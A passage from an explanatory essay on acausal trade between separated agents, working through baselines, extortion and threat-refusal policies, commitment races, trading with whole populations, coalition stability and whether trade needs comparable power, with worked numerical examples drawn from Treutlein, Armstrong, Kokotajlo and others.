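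But a proof can't show why the code has that baseline. S's designer might deliberately remove the free quarter so that S's agent could demand something in return for it. Ord describes the human equivalent, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat, hoping that others will pay him to stop. He replies that such behaviour might reduce the gains from moral trade but is unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers that had this effect. T's and S's designers can't learn from experience like this, so T's designer would have to anticipate the trick and write a program that ignores baselines chosen only to improve S's bargaining position.

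With more than two agents, some may do better by cooperating only with each other than by joining an agreement that protects everyone's baseline. Treutlein gives an example in which three players receive 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each, but the third drops to 5 because it no longer benefits from their separate projects. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so the pair would leave any agreement that protected the third player's baseline of 15. Treutlein suggests lowering each player's baseline to the most it could get if the others, without making threats, made whichever efficient agreements were worst for it.

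### Extortion

A party can also lower the other's baseline by making a threat. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to a game in which each player first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Treutlein works through a case in which both players would get 3 without a deal, but one can threaten an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. With that threat as the baseline, Nash's rule gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5, so the victim does worse than if neither bargaining nor threats had been possible.

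S's agent has no comparable threat against T. The worst it can do to T in its own world is produce nothing for it, which it would do anyway without a deal. In a LessWrong post, Armstrong explains that only utility functions with a "negative side", meaning that someone elsewhere can lower them, are open to extortion. If T were modified to subtract a point for every interrupted computation, it would have a negative side, and S's agent could threaten to start millions of computations and stop them halfway. Armstrong adds that any agent can still be pushed into a bad deal, even if nobody can extort it in this stricter sense.

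The usual reply is that agents should have a policy of ignoring threats. If T's agent would refuse to give in no matter what S's agent threatened, S's agent gains nothing by making a threat and loses resources by carrying it out. If S's agent predicts this correctly, it has no reason to make the threat. Treutlein also thinks it is reasonable for rational agents to refuse, and suspects that threats matter even less in evidential cooperation than in ordinary bargaining.

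But a refusal policy needs a definition of a threat, and that definition depends on the baseline. "I will keep my world unless you give me yours" is an ordinary offer if S's agent would otherwise have kept its world, but closer to extortion if it would otherwise have given T a quarter. Two agents with different views of the baseline may each see the other as the extortionist and refuse a trade that both would have liked.

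### The race to commit

An agent can also gain an advantage by refusing to compromise. Suppose S's designer writes a program that trades only if T's agent gives its whole misplaced world in return for 6% of the misplaced world held by S's agent. T would still gain 0.007, so a program that chose the best response for T would accept. S would gain 0.33 instead of the 0.27 from a full swap.

T's designer can do the same, for example by writing a program that trades only if S gives the whole of its misplaced world for 21% of T's. S would then gain only 0.003. If both designers write programs like this, their demands are incompatible and there is no trade.

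Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in a 2019 forum post, *The commitment races problem*. In everyday bargaining, whoever commits first and lets the other side know wins. T's and S's agents may not share a clock, so "first" has to refer to the order of reasoning. A program that fixes its demand without examining its partner leaves the partner to adapt. This gives both designers a reason to commit before thinking carefully, when they are most likely to make demands that clash.

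Treutlein describes a related difficulty for evidential cooperation. An agent can't first work out what its partner would do and then choose a response, because the partner's behaviour may depend on how the agent is committed to responding. One reader of his draft considered this an underappreciated reason to doubt that such cooperation has practical implications for humans.

T's designer can respond to a greedy program by accepting its offer only some of the time. For example, T's program could accept the 6% offer with a probability of 80%. S would then expect 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26, slightly less than it would get from a full swap. If S's designer foresaw this, they would have no reason to make the greedy demand.

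The same method limits the loss when the agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If S's agent considers equal gains fair and T's agent prefers Nash's rule, T's agent can accept S's terms 88% of the time, which gives each side an expected gain of 0.26. T then loses about an eighth of what the equal-gains deal would have given it. If its agent always refused, T would lose the whole gain.

This policy deters only designers who anticipate it. A program that commits without considering its partner will make its demand anyway, and some trades will fail. S's program must also be willing to trade with a partner that will probably, but not certainly, trade in return. Even so, a designer who expects many different partners has good reason to tolerate some variation in what those partners consider fair. Armstrong expects agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest trading networks,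 though they will probably earn less from each partner.

### One partner or a whole population?

T's agent could work out what the whole population of traders would value and produce that, instead of choosing a particular partner. Some advocates of acausal trade argue that this is more efficient, since many partners can then reward the same act.

Suppose T's agent is misplaced and can give up 0.1 of value to T in one of two ways. It can use its world for S alone, which gains 1, or provide general-purpose space from which 20 different functions gain 0.3 each. Suppose also that each function has a 10% chance of having a misplaced agent in a time-rich world, and that any such agent decides as T's agent does and gives back in proportion to what it received. Helping S alone brings T an expected return of 0.1, which only makes up for what T's agent gives up. Helping all 20 brings an expected return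 of 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The advantage comes from overlap between what different functions value. If each of the 20 needed its own kind of garden, T's agent would have to divide the world among them, and the total benefit would be no greater than from serving S. Armstrong notes that widely shared functions attract more partners, and that where doubt about partners reduces trade twice, their advantage grows faster than the number of partners.

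Functions that are rare or hard to serve may do badly in such a system. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay warns that if everyone supports whatever benefits the most participants, some participants could lose on average by taking part. It recommends that agents also look for neglected functions that they are unusually well placed to help. An agent whose world has an odd mix of resources might do more good by serving one partner that needs exactly that mix than by adding to what everyone else provides.

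A large group also has to decide who belongs to it. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each on their own. The first two can help each other efficiently and get 5 each without the third, which can do little for anyone else. If all three join and use Nash's rule, the first two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67, so the first two would do better to leave. Treutlein proves that, with additive utility and no threats, there is always an arrangement that no subgroup has reason to leave. But Nash's rule doesn't always select one, which makes it a less convincing focal point for a large population than for two agents.

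If the traders instead all maximised a single aggregate function, they would have to agree on its weights, and a careless choice would reward exaggeration. If S's designer multiplied S by 1,000 and everyone maximised T + S, every world would go to S. Supporters of a broader acausal society therefore expect its members to agree on norms as well as trades, and to refuse to deal with those who break them. Many agents would plausibly want a norm against threats, for example, but nobody has shown that separated agents would define a threat the same way.

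What T's agent should do depends mainly on what it knows. If it has good evidence that S's agent exists and makes decisions the same way, a direct swap is simple, and the two agents need to agree only on the terms. If it has only general expectations about other agents, serving a broad class of agents is safer, because the return doesn't depend on guessing correctly about any one of them.

### Does trade require comparable power?

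The weaker agent must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger one. The wiki article suggests that this means the two sides need comparable power, but a much weaker agent can still meet the condition.

In the earlier example of comparative advantage, T's agent had a space-rich world of (20, 80) and S's agent had a much smaller, time-rich world of (8, 2). Both gained if S's agent traded its whole world for between about 4% and 23% of the large one. Under Nash's rule, S's agent gets about 14%. This raises T's score by about 9%, from 26.4 to 28.8, and more than triples S's, from 2.6 to 8.3. Splitting the gains equally would give S only 10% of the large world, so Nash's rule favours the weaker side here. In the example at the start, it favoured T, which was the better-placed side.

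Trade can also benefit both sides when one agent is more likely to be misplaced than the other. If agents must give everything or nothing, S loses when its agent is misplaced more than ten times as often as T's. If they can give part of a world, both can gain beyond that limit. Suppose time-rich worlds are 19 times as common as space-rich ones. Under Nash's rule, a misplaced T agent gives its whole world and a misplaced S agent gives about 27% of its own. T gains 0.25 and S gains 0.025.

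Separation protects the weaker side in some respects. A powerful neighbour could simply take S's world, but T's agent can't reach it and has to give something in return. T's agent also can't wear S's agent down in negotiations. The more patient party gets the better deal in the model with alternating offers, but these two agents never exchange offers.

Finding and checking a partner also uses resources, which can make a trade not worthwhile. If this work used up a tenth of the large world in the example, T would lose about 2.6 to gain 2.5, and its agent should ignore S's agent. If T's world were ten times larger again, even S's entire world would add only about 2% to T's score. A very powerful agent will therefore trade with a weak one only if the weak one is easy to predict, or if the powerful agent can deal with many weak ones at once.
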